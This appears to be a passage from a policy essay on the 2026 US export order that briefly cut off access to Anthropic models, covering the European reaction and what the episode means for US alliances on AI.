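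The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* reported that access would begin to return the next day. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law that requires a fair and transparent process. Such a law would be one restraint on concentrated power, and none was in place in June.

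The order also matters for the "allies" in Amodei's unipolar world, because it made no exception for them. British and Japanese users lost access along with Chinese users. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that the European Commission objected within two days.

Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans overreacted to the shutdown. He sees it as a hasty response to a security problem, for which the administration used export controls because it had no other tool. If it wanted to coerce its allies, he argues, it would have better ways than making its most profitable companies turn off their products. But he also reports that the EU has no guarantee against another shutdown. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western supply chain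 for AI. Its top digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign. His main request was assured access to American chips and models, which he didn't get. The G7 countries discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", but US controls on the most advanced models have only tightened since.

One temporary order shows that allies would have the technology on American terms, which can change in an afternoon, though it doesn't prove that Washington would keep very powerful AI to itself. In Anthropic's good scenario for 2028, the American lead attracts allies, and the alliance strengthens the lead. Reiners describes the opposite, in which the EU and Canada look together for alternatives to American AI, and cheap Chinese open models become more tempting because nobody in Washington can switch them off.
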